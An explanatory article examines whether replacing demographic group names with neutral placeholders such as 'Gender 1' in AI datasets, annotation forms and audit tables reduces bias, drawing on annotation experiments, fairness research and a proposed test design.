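# Placeholder labels for demographic groups in AI datasets and models, and whether they reduce bias

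## What are placeholder labels for demographic groups, and where are they used?

A placeholder label is a neutral name, such as "Gender 1", that stands for a demographic group without identifying it. Teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort people into such groups for many reasons. They may want enough women in the photographs used to train a face detector, or they may need to check whether a hiring model passes over older applicants. They usually use named labels, such as "woman" or "man". Teams that use placeholders instead hope that the people handling the data will bring fewer unconscious assumptions to their work. No known study compares placeholder names with real ones, so the case for and against them rests mostly on related evidence from annotation experiments, fairness research, and the long experience of medicine and hiring with blinding. Blinding means keeping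 information from a person so that it cannot sway their judgement.

This table shows eight invented job applicants as they might appear in a hiring model's training data. The last two columns hold the same information under different names.

| Applicant | Years of experience | Test score | Shortlisted | Gender (named) | Gender (placeholder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 71 | No | woman | Gender 1 |
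| 2 | 3 | 64 | Yes | man | Gender 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 82 | Yes | woman | Gender 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | Yes | man | Gender 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 58 | No | woman | Gender 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 77 | Yes | man | Gender 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 69 | No | woman | Gender 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | No | man | Gender 2 |

Only the name has changed. Applicants 1, 3, 5 and 7 are still grouped together, and their experience, scores and outcomes are the same. Any statistics that depend on the grouping are also unchanged. A program using either column would calculate that one in four of these applicants made the shortlist, compared with three in four of the others. But a human reader no longer knows that the group with the lower rate is women.

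That knowledge is kept in the key, the record of which placeholder stands for which group. The placeholder hides very little if everyone on the project can open the key. If the team has destroyed the key, the data are still split into two groups, but nobody can tell which demographic group is worse off.

In this example, gender is an axis, and women and men are groups on it. "Gender 1" hides the group but reveals the axis, whereas a heading like "Attribute A" would hide both. Published work uses this vocabulary rather loosely. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) list "demographic attributes", "protected categories" and "sensitive features" among the terms in use, and observe that authors mostly mean the variables for which they want to compute a fairness metric, without much thought about what a variable captures. For example, "woman" in a column might record what a person reported, what a stranger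 guessed from a photograph or what an algorithm inferred from shopping habits, and "Gender 1" is just as ambiguous unless the documentation explains it.

A team might want to hide a demographic group's name from annotators or developers. Annotators label the images, text, audio or records that the team uses to train or test a model. Developers define the categories, build the model or decide what to do with its results.

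### Where a label can appear

A group label can appear on an annotation form, in a dataset column, among a model's output classes or in an audit table, and a placeholder would have a different effect in each.

On an annotation form, a person often has to choose the label. Google Research's *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations* describes such a form for Open Images, a large public set of labelled photographs. Under the older procedure, annotators drew a box around each figure and gave it the most specific class available, such as "girl". Under the newer one, they always draw a box for "person", which then gets separate labels for perceived gender presentation (predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown) and perceived age. To limit unconscious bias, Google Research reminded the annotators that norms of gender expression vary across cultures and have changed over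 time. All the labels on this form are named, and they probably have to be, because an annotator choosing between "Presentation 1" and "Presentation 2" would need instructions for telling them apart, and those instructions would reveal what the placeholders mean. A placeholder can only be useful on a form that gives the group as context for some other judgement, such as a line reading "Speaker: Gender 2" above a comment that the annotator must rate for rudeness.

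In a dataset, the label is a column heading with values beneath it, as in the table of applicants. Developers see it whenever they load the file, plot a chart or look through a model's mistakes.

A model can also produce the label itself. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested commercial image-labelling services on photographs of faces, and found "Man", "Woman", "Boy" and "Girl" among the labels returned by Clarifai and Amazon. Some pictures of females were labelled "Man", some pictures of males were labelled "Woman", and others were given both labels. A service that returned "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" would make the same errors, but its customers would find them harder to notice and could do little with the output without a key to the labels.

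Neutral codes are already ordinary in audit tables, which compare a system's errors or decisions across groups. *FairMask* (2021), a paper on a method for making classifiers fairer, gives a common measure called the statistical parity difference:

SPD = P(Y = 1 | PA = 0) − P(Y = 1 | PA = 1)

Here Y = 1 means a favourable prediction, and PA is the protected attribute, with one group coded 0 and the other 1. If the shortlist above were a model's output, with women coded 0 and men coded 1, the result would be 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Swapping the codes would change the result to +0.5, but the size of the gap would stay the same. *FairMask* uses zeros and ones for algebraic convenience, but it also calls group 0 "unprivileged" and group 1 "privileged", so the codes don't hide which group is assumed to be worse off.

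### Practices that resemble placeholders

Numeric codes often have published meanings, even though they look like placeholders. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Codes for the representation of human sexes* (2022) is the international standard for recording sex in data. It uses 0 for not known, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. The standard is meant to let organisations exchange records without depending on any one language, and an annex translates the four codes for a long list of countries. It is useful only because everyone can decode it. According to ISO/IEC, male is 1 and female is 2 because that was the predominant practice in the countries involved, and the order does not indicate importance or rank. The 2022 edition also makes clear that the codes do not cover gender identities.

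This standard matters when choosing placeholders because people who are used to it may assume they know what the numbers mean, even if the team has withheld the key. A developer who has spent years with ISO-coded data may well read "Gender 1" as male. In the table of applicants she would be wrong, and holding a false belief about the groups is arguably worse than knowing which is which. Drawing the numbers at random makes such guesses unreliable but doesn't prevent them. Letters or colours would avoid the association altogether.

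Codes may also damage the grouping, which a placeholder by definition leaves intact. German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s that is popular with fairness researchers, has a coded field for "personal status and sex". Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Turning the Tables* that the values of this field overlap, so an applicant's sex can't be recovered from it, even with a key to the codes.

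A service can also remove demographic labels entirely. On February 19, 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service, which developers use to label the contents of images, stopped returning "man" and "woman" and began returning "person". Google said in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance, and that removing the labels fits its principle of avoiding unfair bias. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman told VentureBeat that he welcomed the change. He had led a University of Colorado study in which commercial services misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time. But one developer accused Google of putting political correctness ahead of product quality, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020).

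Google's approach would change the label for all eight applicants in the table to "person", removing both the group names and the difference between one in four and three in four. But deleting the labels avoids an objection that applies to placeholders. The linguist Angus Grieve-Smith, quoted by The Next Web, said that anyone who classifies people automatically has to choose the categories beforehand, and that this choice carries many assumptions. Replacing "woman" and "man" with "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" keeps all of those assumptions, including that there are two groups.

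Google does not seem to have brought back gendered labels. Google Cloud introduced new label-detection models in late 2020 and August 2024, and neither announcement mentions such labels returning. In a copy of the *Cloud Vision* release notes feed from August 30, 2026, the latest entry was from December 2024. These records cover only what Google announced, so the service would have to be tested again to find out what the current model returns. Deleting an output class also differs from removing the group attribute from a model's inputs, a technique that has its own research literature.

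A placeholder label always stands for a group that somebody has already defined, but some methods don't start from a demographic category. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, describes one called cohort discovery, in which an analyst uses pattern detection to find groups of people with bad outcomes, without naming any demographic characteristic (CDT 2024). These groups may or may not match women, or any other group that the law protects.

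Some labels group people by a measured trait instead of a demographic category. An auditor might sort photographs by skin tone instead of race, or recordings by pitch instead of gender. Almeida (2021), in the master's dissertation *Impact of Vocal Traits Distribution on Speech Applications' Performance and Bias*, argues for doing this with speech data. Companies that sell recordings commonly balance them by the speakers' self-reported gender. Almeida objects that gender describes a voice poorly, that buyers can't easily check what a contributor typed into an online form, and that the labels may entrench ideas of how a man is supposed to sound. He assembled training sets of 100 and 200 hours, balanced some of them by acoustic measurements, and trained speech recognisers on them. Pitch and spectral centroid (roughly, how bright a voice sounds) worked best. Compared with balancing by gender,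 they improved performance by two percentage points and narrowed the gaps between gender groups and between age groups.

This result is encouraging for trait labels but doesn't show whether placeholders help, because the gain came from regrouping the speakers. Grouping by pitch can put a woman with a low voice and a man with a high one in the same group, which renaming the groups can't do. Almeida also needed the old labels to show that the gaps had narrowed, and he thinks measuring across social groups is still relevant.

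CSIRO's *Improve feature-based labelling and formulate more precise notions about user identity* (2023), guidance from Australia's national science agency, applies the idea to faces and suggests that labels such as "beard", "makeup" and "dress" could replace gender classes. CSIRO calls these markers neutral, but they are hardly neutral for the purpose of blinding, because most readers can infer a good deal about gender from a column headed "beard". A feature that reveals group membership without naming it is called a proxy.

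### Documented uses

Published sources document few true placeholders, and the clearest cases label synthetic voices rather than people. Until 2021, the settings for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, offered a "male" and a "female" voice for each accent. In March of that year, the technology writer John Gruber found that a test version instead used numbered labels, starting with "Voice 1" (Gruber, 2021). AppleInsider's *Siri gets two new voices, user choice at setup in iOS 14.5* connects the change with the habit of casting women as assistants, and Apple (2021) confirmed at the public release that Siri no longer had a default voice. Apple cited its commitment to diversity and inclusion when discussing the new voices and the choice at setup, but gave no separate reason for dropping "male" and "female".

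In 2018, Google replaced the names "Voice 1" to "Voice 8" in its Assistant with randomly assigned colours, so that pink, for example, need not belong to a female voice (BGR, 2018). If the colours differ from one user to the next, no shared association between a colour and a gender can form. When Google later added voices in nine countries, it explained that people enjoy finding the voice that sounds right to them, and that it was important to present the voices without any labels. New users in those countries had an even chance of starting with the "red" voice or the "orange" one.

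These names are a nearly pure example of placeholder labels, because they let people judge a voice before a gendered word can influence them. The setting is also an easy one, since the person choosing is a customer picking a voice for a phone. The names hide gender only until the voice speaks, and most listeners will assign it a gender within a sentence. Neither company published any measurement of whether the new names changed what people chose.

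The nearest case among datasets of real people is *FairJob* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024), from the advertising company Criteo. It contains 1,072,226 records of job advertisements from a five-month campaign, with a two-valued column named "protected_attribute". The name does not show which attribute is meant, but the paper states that the column is a proxy for gender. Criteo did not know its users' gender, so the researchers estimated it from shopping data. They could assign a gender to about 40% of products, based on the product category or information from the client, and gave each user the gender most common among the products that user had interacted with.

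Vladimirova and colleagues anonymised the names of the other features for business confidentiality, scrambled the values so that nobody could reconstruct them, and pseudonymised the users (replaced their identities with codes) as a legal safeguard for privacy. They published the data so that others could measure how far predictions differ between gender groups. They do not suggest that a vague heading makes researchers less biased.

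Anonymising a dataset can easily remove too much for fairness research. The career network XING released over 10 million interactions between users and job postings for a 2017 competition, with most attributes anonymised. *Synthetic Attribute Data for Evaluating Consumer-side Fairness* (2018) notes that this ruled out any use of demographic information in such research. Jesus and colleagues make the same complaint about a well-known dataset of some 300,000 European card transactions, whose columns have names like V1 and V2. Each of those columns is a mathematical mixture of the original ones, so the dataset has no identifiable groups to label, even with placeholders.

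Beyond these cases, no known dataset, model documentation or company policy replaces the names of real groups with "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" to make annotators or developers less biased. Private teams may well do this without telling anyone, and outsiders usually learn about such practices only from interviews with technology workers.

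## How could hiding a group's name reduce bias?

The case for placeholder labels assumes that naming a group can bias the people who annotate data. For example, an annotator rating a comment for rudeness might see "Speaker: woman" on her form. The word "woman" may bring to mind a stereotype, such as that women ought to be gentle. A blunt comment then seems ruder than it would from a man, so she rates it 4 out of 5 instead of 3. When thousands of other ratings in the dataset lean the same way, a model trained on them can learn to score women more harshly. The hope is that if the form had "Speaker: Gender 1" instead, the stereotype would not come to mind and she would give the comment a 3.

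Developers could go through the same steps when reading a table of results. A developer who sees that a hiring model wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 4% of qualified men may find the gap unsurprising, assume the women's applications explain it, and leave the model as it is.

Placeholders can only affect judgements that people make while looking at them. In the earlier table of eight job applicants, recruiters chose the shortlist before anyone built the dataset. If they favoured men, the "Shortlisted" column reflects that, and changing the heading of the gender column doesn't alter those decisions.

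### Four conditions

For a placeholder to reduce bias in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The person making the judgement has no other cue to the group.
2. The person can't guess the key.
3. The judgement has room for bias.
4. The name would have caused the bias, and not something else.

A few obvious cases are often enough for someone to work out that "Gender 1" means women, and they then know the gender of every person in the file. A cue such as a voice or a first name reveals only one person's gender at a time, and the next speaker's may be harder to identify.

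A simple model shows how much a leak matters. Suppose an annotator rates a comment *b* points ruder whenever she believes that a woman wrote it. With named labels, women's comments score *b* points higher than identical comments from men. With placeholders she has to guess, and she guesses correctly with probability *p*. Women's comments then get the extra *b* points with probability *p*, and men's comments get them with probability 1 − *p*, which leaves an average gap of

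gap = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* = (2*p* − 1)*b*

If she does no better than chance (*p* = 0.5), the gap disappears. At 75% accuracy, half of it remains, and at 95%, nine tenths. If she is wrong more often than right, as a developer misled by the ISO codes could be, the gap reverses and she is harsher on men.

The formula assumes that people act on a guess as firmly as on a stated fact. If they are more cautious with guesses, placeholders would work better than it predicts. The formula also describes only averages. An annotator who guesses at random still adds *b* points to half the comments, but spreads the unfairness evenly between women and men.

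Stereotypes can easily influence annotators who have little to go on except their impressions, such as when they judge whether a cyclist in a photograph looks trustworthy. Bias has almost no effect on simpler judgements, such as whether the photograph contains a bicycle, and annotators will mostly agree on those whoever is riding it.

Hiding a group's name would not remove bias that has another cause. This is easy to overlook because biased results look much the same whatever caused them. An annotator may mark a comment as rude because she dislikes the dialect it is written in. The instructions may define "professional" hair in a way that excludes many Black women, or the dataset may contain too few women for a model to learn from.

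### A face and a table of error rates

An annotator can form an impression of gender from a face without a label. Suppose she must rate how professional each person looks, and the form shows "Gender 1" above the photograph. Hair, clothes and features will have suggested a gender before she reads the line, so any stereotype comes to mind anyway, and it can easily influence such a subjective rating. After a few photographs, she will also have worked out which gender "Gender 1" refers to. From then on, the placeholder works just like a named label, and can even reveal the gender of someone whose picture left her unsure.

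Placeholder labels are more promising for an analyst reading a table of error rates, who sees no faces and hears no voices, only that the model fails 12% of the time for Gender 1 and 4% for Gender 2. Some clinical trials blind their statisticians in a similar way, by giving the treatment groups coded names. But the analyst may still infer the group from the result. If she has read that similar systems tend to fail women more often, she will probably assume that Gender 1 is women. Group sizes can also reveal which label is which. If a pool of engineering applicants is 85% Gender 2, most readers would guess that Gender 2 is men. If analysts guess correctly 80% of the time, the formula leaves 60% of the original bias in place.

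The group's name can't bias the arithmetic in her table, since 12% is three times 4% whatever the group is called. But she then has to decide whether the gap is big enough to delay a release, whether to blame the training data or the applicants, and how many days to spend on the problem. The name could well influence these decisions. A deadline or doubts about a small sample could also influence them, and a placeholder wouldn't prevent that.

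The two cases also differ in whether a placeholder is useful. If an annotator is rating typed comments that give no hint of the writer's gender, and she can't guess the key, she learns nothing useful from "Speaker: Gender 2". The team could delete the line and get the same protection. An analyst needs the grouping because her job is to compare the groups, and a placeholder lets her do that while hiding their names.

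### What a neutral name can still do

People can treat a group unfairly even when the group means nothing to anyone. In 1971 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published what became the standard demonstration. They asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately that he or she belonged to a group, such as the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". The researchers assigned the groups at random, but participants believed the assignment reflected their answers. None of them knew who else was in their group. Participants then divided money between anonymous others by choosing from lists of paired payments. Different choices gave their own group the most money, divided the money most fairly, or put their own group furthest ahead of the other.

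In *Minimal Group Effect*, a recent overview of this research, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report that participants consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total that the two groups received. Some accepted less for their own group to widen its lead. Tajfel explained to general readers in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) that simply dividing people into groups can be enough to make them discriminate.

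A much larger experiment came close to using placeholders. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into groups using a colour-identification task. Each participant then competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, which made the groups matter more. After that, participants repeatedly chose between keeping more points for themselves and giving up a few so that another player would gain many more. The screen showed that player's group only as a number, with 1 for the same team and 0 for a different team.

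The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other player was on the same team. Someone who was generous to the other team 20% of the time would be generous to their own team about 53% of the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, though its strength varied a good deal. The participants who cared most about other people's payoffs also favoured their own team more strongly.

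This result suggests that neutral names may not prevent favouritism if everyone can see the key. Labels as neutral as 1 and 0 still had a large effect, because the participants knew what the numbers meant and which team was theirs. The result applies much less when the key is hidden, because an annotator who doesn't know whether she belongs to "Gender 1" or "Gender 2" can't favour her own group, at least not on purpose or through the label. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also report that favouritism grows when experimenters encourage loyalty or competition and shrinks when they emphasise equality, so the wording of the annotators' instructions may matter whether or not the names are hidden.

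Hiding the key keeps old beliefs about a group out of the work, but people can form new ones. An analyst who spends weeks with the same data may begin to say that "Gender 1 applicants score lower". Linguists call this a generic statement because it is about the group as a whole, not particular members. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism*, studied the effect of such statements using pictures of an invented group called Zarpies. The Zarpies differed in race, sex and age, so they didn't match any group the participants already knew. Some participants heard that Zarpies in general had a trait, such as a fear of ladybirds, while others heard the same thing about one Zarpie at a time. Those who heard the generic statements were more likely to treat Zarpies as a group whose members are alike because of something in their nature.

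A later study complicates this. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, using generic statements about either biological or cultural traits. The children always concluded that the traits were no accident, but they didn't always attribute them to biology. Four- and five-year-olds thought the group's members had learned the traits. Older children chose biology or learning depending on the kind of trait.

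Neither study tested placeholders, and a professional analyst may not reason like a six-year-old. But both studies found that a generic statement makes a pattern seem like a real fact about the group. The pattern in the analyst's data may come from 40 badly scanned application forms. If she has come to think of Gender 1 as the group that scores lower, even without knowing which gender it is, she may not look for those forms. It would probably help to write "the applicants coded Gender 1 in this sample scored lower", which is clumsier but limits the claim to the data.

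Numbers might also suggest an order, making "Gender 1" seem like the default or the more important group. This is plausible, but no known study shows that numbering demographic groups 1 and 2 makes people rank them. The experiment by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup can't settle this, because 1 always meant the participant's own team. It is also unclear what effect an implied rank would have. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues found that high-status groups in minimal-group experiments sometimes discriminated more, sometimes less, and sometimes no differently. A team worried about rank could swap the numbers for half of its annotators, so that any advantage of being "1" would apply equally to both groups.

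### Who comes to mind when a group has no name

People may also fill in a missing name themselves. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, left groups unnamed to limit the biases that might come from focusing on particular groups, a reason much like the one behind placeholder labels. They also wanted to see which groups people would think of on their own.

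The 1,193 participants, all in the United States, read about an algorithm that helped either companies choose whom to interview or courts decide on bail. Some read that it favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, some that it favoured historically privileged groups, and some that it treated all groups equally. A control group read nothing about whom it favoured. No version mentioned race, gender or any other demographic characteristic. After rating the algorithm, participants wrote down which historically marginalised groups in their country came to mind, and many listed more than one.

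| Group mentioned as marginalised | All participants | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic groups | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| Women or men | 23.1% | 30.6% | 15.5% |
| People on low incomes | 15.6% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 12.8% | 15.4% | 10.3% |

Most people thought of race, and the setting influenced what else they thought of. Participants mentioned women or men twice as often in the hiring study as in the bail study, and people on low incomes twice as often in the bail study as in the hiring study. Liberals mentioned race and gender more often than conservatives did. In the hiring study, the odds of mentioning women or men as marginalised were about three times as high for women and non-binary participants as for men.

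People still disagreed about the algorithms when the groups were unnamed. In the bail study, participants who were not White rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups 0.79 points fairer than White participants did, on a scale from 0 to 6. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree partly because they have different groups in mind.

This study did not test placeholders, and "historically marginalised" is a much stronger hint about who is meant than "Gender 1". None of the participants saw named groups, so the results can't show whether leaving the names out made anyone less biased. Participants also listed the groups only after rating the algorithm, in answer to a direct question, and some may not have pictured anyone until then. Still, the answers suggest that the subject of a dataset can partly reveal which groups its placeholders stand for. If a column in a set of American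 bail records is headed "Attribute A", many readers will probably assume that it means race.

### A direct test

Researchers could test placeholders with a fairly simple experiment. They would write comments that give no clue to the writer's gender and ask many annotators to rate them for rudeness. A random third of the annotators would see each comment under a named label, a third under a placeholder, and a third with no label. A computer would randomly present each comment as a woman's or a man's, so only the label could cause a difference in the ratings. To see what happens when there are other cues to gender, the researchers could repeat the experiment with recordings of women and men reading the same comments aloud.

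In each condition, the researchers would measure the gap between the ratings of women's and men's comments. If placeholders work, the gap should be smaller with "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" than with "woman" and "man". A comparison with annotators who saw no label would show whether placeholders have any advantage over deleting the line. "Gender 1" would mean women for half of the placeholder group and men for the other half, which would reveal any effect of the numbers themselves. At the end, everyone in the placeholder group would guess which gender each label stood for and say how sure they were. This would measure unblinding, which is when a blinded person learns or guesses the hidden information.

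A version for developers would use a table of error rates. Every participant would see a 12% error rate for one group and 4% for the other. The group with the higher rate would be women for some participants and men for others, and the table would either name the groups or use placeholders. Participants would then decide whether to release the model and explain what they thought had caused the gap. If their decisions varied with which group had the higher rate only when the groups were named, the names must have caused the difference.

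Testing whether placeholders reduce bias requires a task in which group names affect people's judgments, because placeholders can't reduce a bias that isn't there. In *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* (Mayer and Kimmerle, 2025), participants saw a numerical estimate, supposedly from an earlier contributor, and either kept it or changed it. In one experiment, 186 participants saw an icon showing the contributor's gender, and in another, 302 saw which of two arbitrary groups the contributor belonged to. Neither had a significant effect on how often people changed the estimate or by how much. Mayer and Kimmerle had expected some effect, since earlier research had found that people take less advice from members of another group. A placeholder would have seemed to remove all bias in this task, even though the group labels had caused no significant bias in the first place.

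The sample would also have to be large. Suppose named labels produce a gap of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary) and placeholders remove all of it. With one rating per person, researchers would need about 780 people for each of the four combinations of label type and gender, or roughly 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If placeholders removed only half the gap, researchers would need about 12,500 people in total. Asking each person to rate many comments would considerably reduce these numbers.

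No known study has run either version of this test. The closest experiments on annotators change what people know about a speaker or writer, but don't compare a group's real name with a neutral one.

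## Do placeholder labels make annotators less biased?

An annotator who has to sort photographs of people into "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" needs a definition or some examples, and she can tell from either which label means "woman" and which means "man". She will probably sort people the same way she would have with those words as the labels.

Placeholders look more useful when annotators are judging something other than the group, such as how competent a person seems or whether a comment is offensive. But annotators still see the face or read the dialect, so they usually have another cue to the group. The most closely related evidence suggests that placeholders would make little difference in most annotation work. In one well-known experiment, annotators judged a group less harshly after researchers told them more about that group.

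### Labels without definitions

Few teams define the labels they use. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, read the documentation of 92 image databases that researchers use to build and test facial analysis systems. In 33 of them every image had a gender label, and 15 of those had race labels too. Only two of the 33 gave a source for their gender categories, and only four described how the labels were assigned. The documentation of race was slightly better, with three of the 15 databases giving a source and six describing the process.

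Some of the categories need explaining. The Radboud Faces Database has two racial categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig has "male" and "attractive woman" but no "female". In MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, 33 people had records that listed different races. The MORPH team settled some cases by majority and others by inspecting the photographs until its members broadly agreed, and marked some people "Other".

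Most of these databases give no definition of a label beyond its name. An annotator who reads "male" will apply whatever she already takes the word to mean, including any assumptions about how men look. If the team only changed "male" to "Gender 2", she would have no instructions. A team that used placeholders would therefore have to write down its criteria, which could be the most useful effect of placeholders on this kind of task.

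The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, one of the two databases with a source for its gender categories, shows what such criteria look like. Its gender labels are based on each politician's name, title (such as "Mr" or "Ms") and appearance. Anyone can read that rule and object to it. But the rule works just as well with named labels, so a team could write such a rule without using placeholders.

Annotators use their own judgment when instructions are incomplete. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collect and label images. Clients expected them to work quickly and objectively, but the workers' social positions influenced how they understood identity categories. Social biases entered the data when clients' instructions didn't address this influence. A placeholder without a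 definition would leave even more to the worker's judgment.

### Guessing gender from the scene

Annotators also assign a gender when they can't see one. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that searches image datasets for possible biases, and tests it on Open Images and COCO, a popular set of captioned photographs. The researchers picked out people whose gender an annotator probably couldn't have identified, because the figure covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or face-detection software found no face. Of these people, 77% were labeled male in COCO and 69% in Open Images.

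The setting seemed to influence the guess. For these unidentifiable figures, "male" was 4.5 times as common as "female" in outdoor transport scenes, 2.9 times as common on sports fields and in parks, and only 1.2 times as common in shops and restaurants.

These ratios probably overstate how much the annotators were guessing. There may have been more men than women in those streets and on those pitches, and nobody knows the true proportions. Face detectors also miss people photographed from behind, whose hair or clothes may have suggested their gender to the annotators. Still, a figure a few dozen pixels high gives very little evidence of gender, and the annotators should have been much more willing to leave it out.

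Placeholders would not have helped, partly because researchers derived the gender labels from COCO's captions, which annotators had written without being asked for anyone's gender. The researchers counted an image as male if at least one caption contained "man" and none contained "woman". An annotator who assumes that a distant motorcyclist is a man will write "man" whatever the dataset's columns are called. If a form asked for the rider's gender, she would make the same assumption and tick "Gender 2", as long as she knew that it meant "male".

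Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators clearer guidance and removing gender labels from images where nobody could determine the gender. An "unknown" option, like the one on Google's newer Open Images form, lets annotators follow that advice.

### Rating a face

In the tasks so far, annotators recorded gender itself. In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) studied annotators who judged something other than gender about people whose faces they could see.

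They collected 56 passport-style photographs from people who described their own ethnicity and sex, with four photographs for each combination of seven ethnicities and two sexes. They then recruited 98 annotators, balanced in the same way, and showed each of them 14 faces, one from every combination. The annotators estimated each person's income on a scale from "low" to "high" and answered questions about how warm, competent, high-status and competitive the person seemed. They had only the photographs, which don't show what someone earns.

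The table gives the size of each significant effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the variation explained by the other factors is excluded. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

| Factor | Income | Status | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity of the person pictured | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Sex of the person pictured | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
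| Annotator's ethnicity | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Annotator's sex | not significant | not significant | 0.04 |

Annotators tended to estimate higher incomes for people they saw as having higher status (correlation 0.78). Haliburton and colleagues take this as a sign that stereotypes help explain the estimates.

These differences appeared without a group name beside the photographs, so hiding group names doesn't prevent them.

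According to Haliburton and colleagues, a more diverse pool of annotators wouldn't solve the problem either. Annotators of different ethnicities gave different ratings overall, but the gaps between ratings of the pictured groups did not vary significantly with the annotator's ethnicity, except for competitiveness. If everyone shares roughly the same stereotype, averaging their answers preserves it. The study had only 14 annotators of each ethnicity, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

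The effects of the faces are also less certain than they look in the table. Each ethnicity was represented by eight people, so one man in an expensive-looking shirt could noticeably raise his group's average. Real incomes also differ between groups. The analysis compared the estimates with each other, not with what the people in the photographs earned, so it can't distinguish a stereotype from a correct guess.

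In a second experiment, Haliburton and colleagues asked 210 annotators to draw boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes. Accuracy varied with the annotators' ethnicity (a medium effect) but not with their sex. The researchers don't know why, and they warn readers not to conclude that some ethnic groups are better annotators. Differences in equipment, pay or practice could explain the difference in accuracy. Placeholder labels could not have removed it, because the task didn't mention any demographic groups.

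### When more information helped

The dialect of a written comment may suggest its writer's demographic group, although placeholders seem better suited to comments than to images of people because comments don't show a face. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do.

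In one existing dataset of about 25,000 tweets, the more a tweet's words resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive (correlation 0.42). A classifier trained on that dataset marked 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective, a commercial tool, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, though AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless.

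Perspective's annotators labelled text without any information about the writer, so the group's name was already hidden from them, yet a model trained on their labels still penalised AAE. The correlation between AAE and toxicity labels doesn't by itself prove that annotators were biased, because the AAE tweets in a dataset might really have been ruder. Sap and colleagues assume that no dialect is more toxic than another on average, and they acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

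They then ran an experiment in which some annotators learned more about the tweet. They took 1,351 tweets from two datasets, chosen to cover different dialects and levels of toxicity, and collected five annotations of each tweet in each of three conditions. Different people worked in each condition:

- The control group saw only the tweet.
- The dialect group also saw which dialect a language model had detected, with instructions to think of dialect as a proxy for the writer's race.
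- The race group received instructions to consider the writer's likely race, based on the detected dialect.

All the annotators answered two questions. Was the tweet offensive to them, and could anyone find it offensive? Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For AAE tweets, the answers were:

| Condition | "Yes", offensive to anyone | Mean, offensive to anyone | Mean, offensive to the annotator |
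|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Information about dialect and information about race each lowered the "offensive to anyone" score by 0.11, a fifth of its original value. Information about race also made annotators less likely to take offence themselves. The drop in the dialect group was smaller and not statistically significant.

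This is probably because a word can be rude in one dialect and ordinary in another. An annotator who doesn't recognise AAE may read "his ass" as an insult and rate the text harshly. The group's name helps to correct this misreading because knowing the dialect gives her a reason to think the writer just meant "him".

This experiment did not test placeholders, since no annotator saw a neutral name such as "Dialect A". It also combined the information with instructions to think about it, so the effect of a label alone is unknown. The control condition is probably the best guide to a placeholder's effect, because "Dialect A" would give annotators no useful information beyond the text. If so, the AAE tweets would have scored about 0.55 with a placeholder.

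It is also unclear whether the lower scores were fairer. Sap and colleagues point out that 75% of their annotators were white, and that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may avoid relying on stereotypes. Some annotators may therefore have given a tweet a lower score when told its writer was probably Black, without understanding it any better. The published means are for AAE tweets, so part of the drop could have come from annotators being more lenient towards all writers. Ratings of the same tweets by AAE speakers would have helped show which scores were more accurate.

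No replication of this experiment seems to exist. The most relevant follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), looked at annotators' identities and beliefs. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE tweets. Conservative annotators rated the tweets as more offensive and more racist. Annotators with more traditional values or more racist beliefs did too, to varying degrees. Matching annotators to writers by race might therefore do little to fix the problem.

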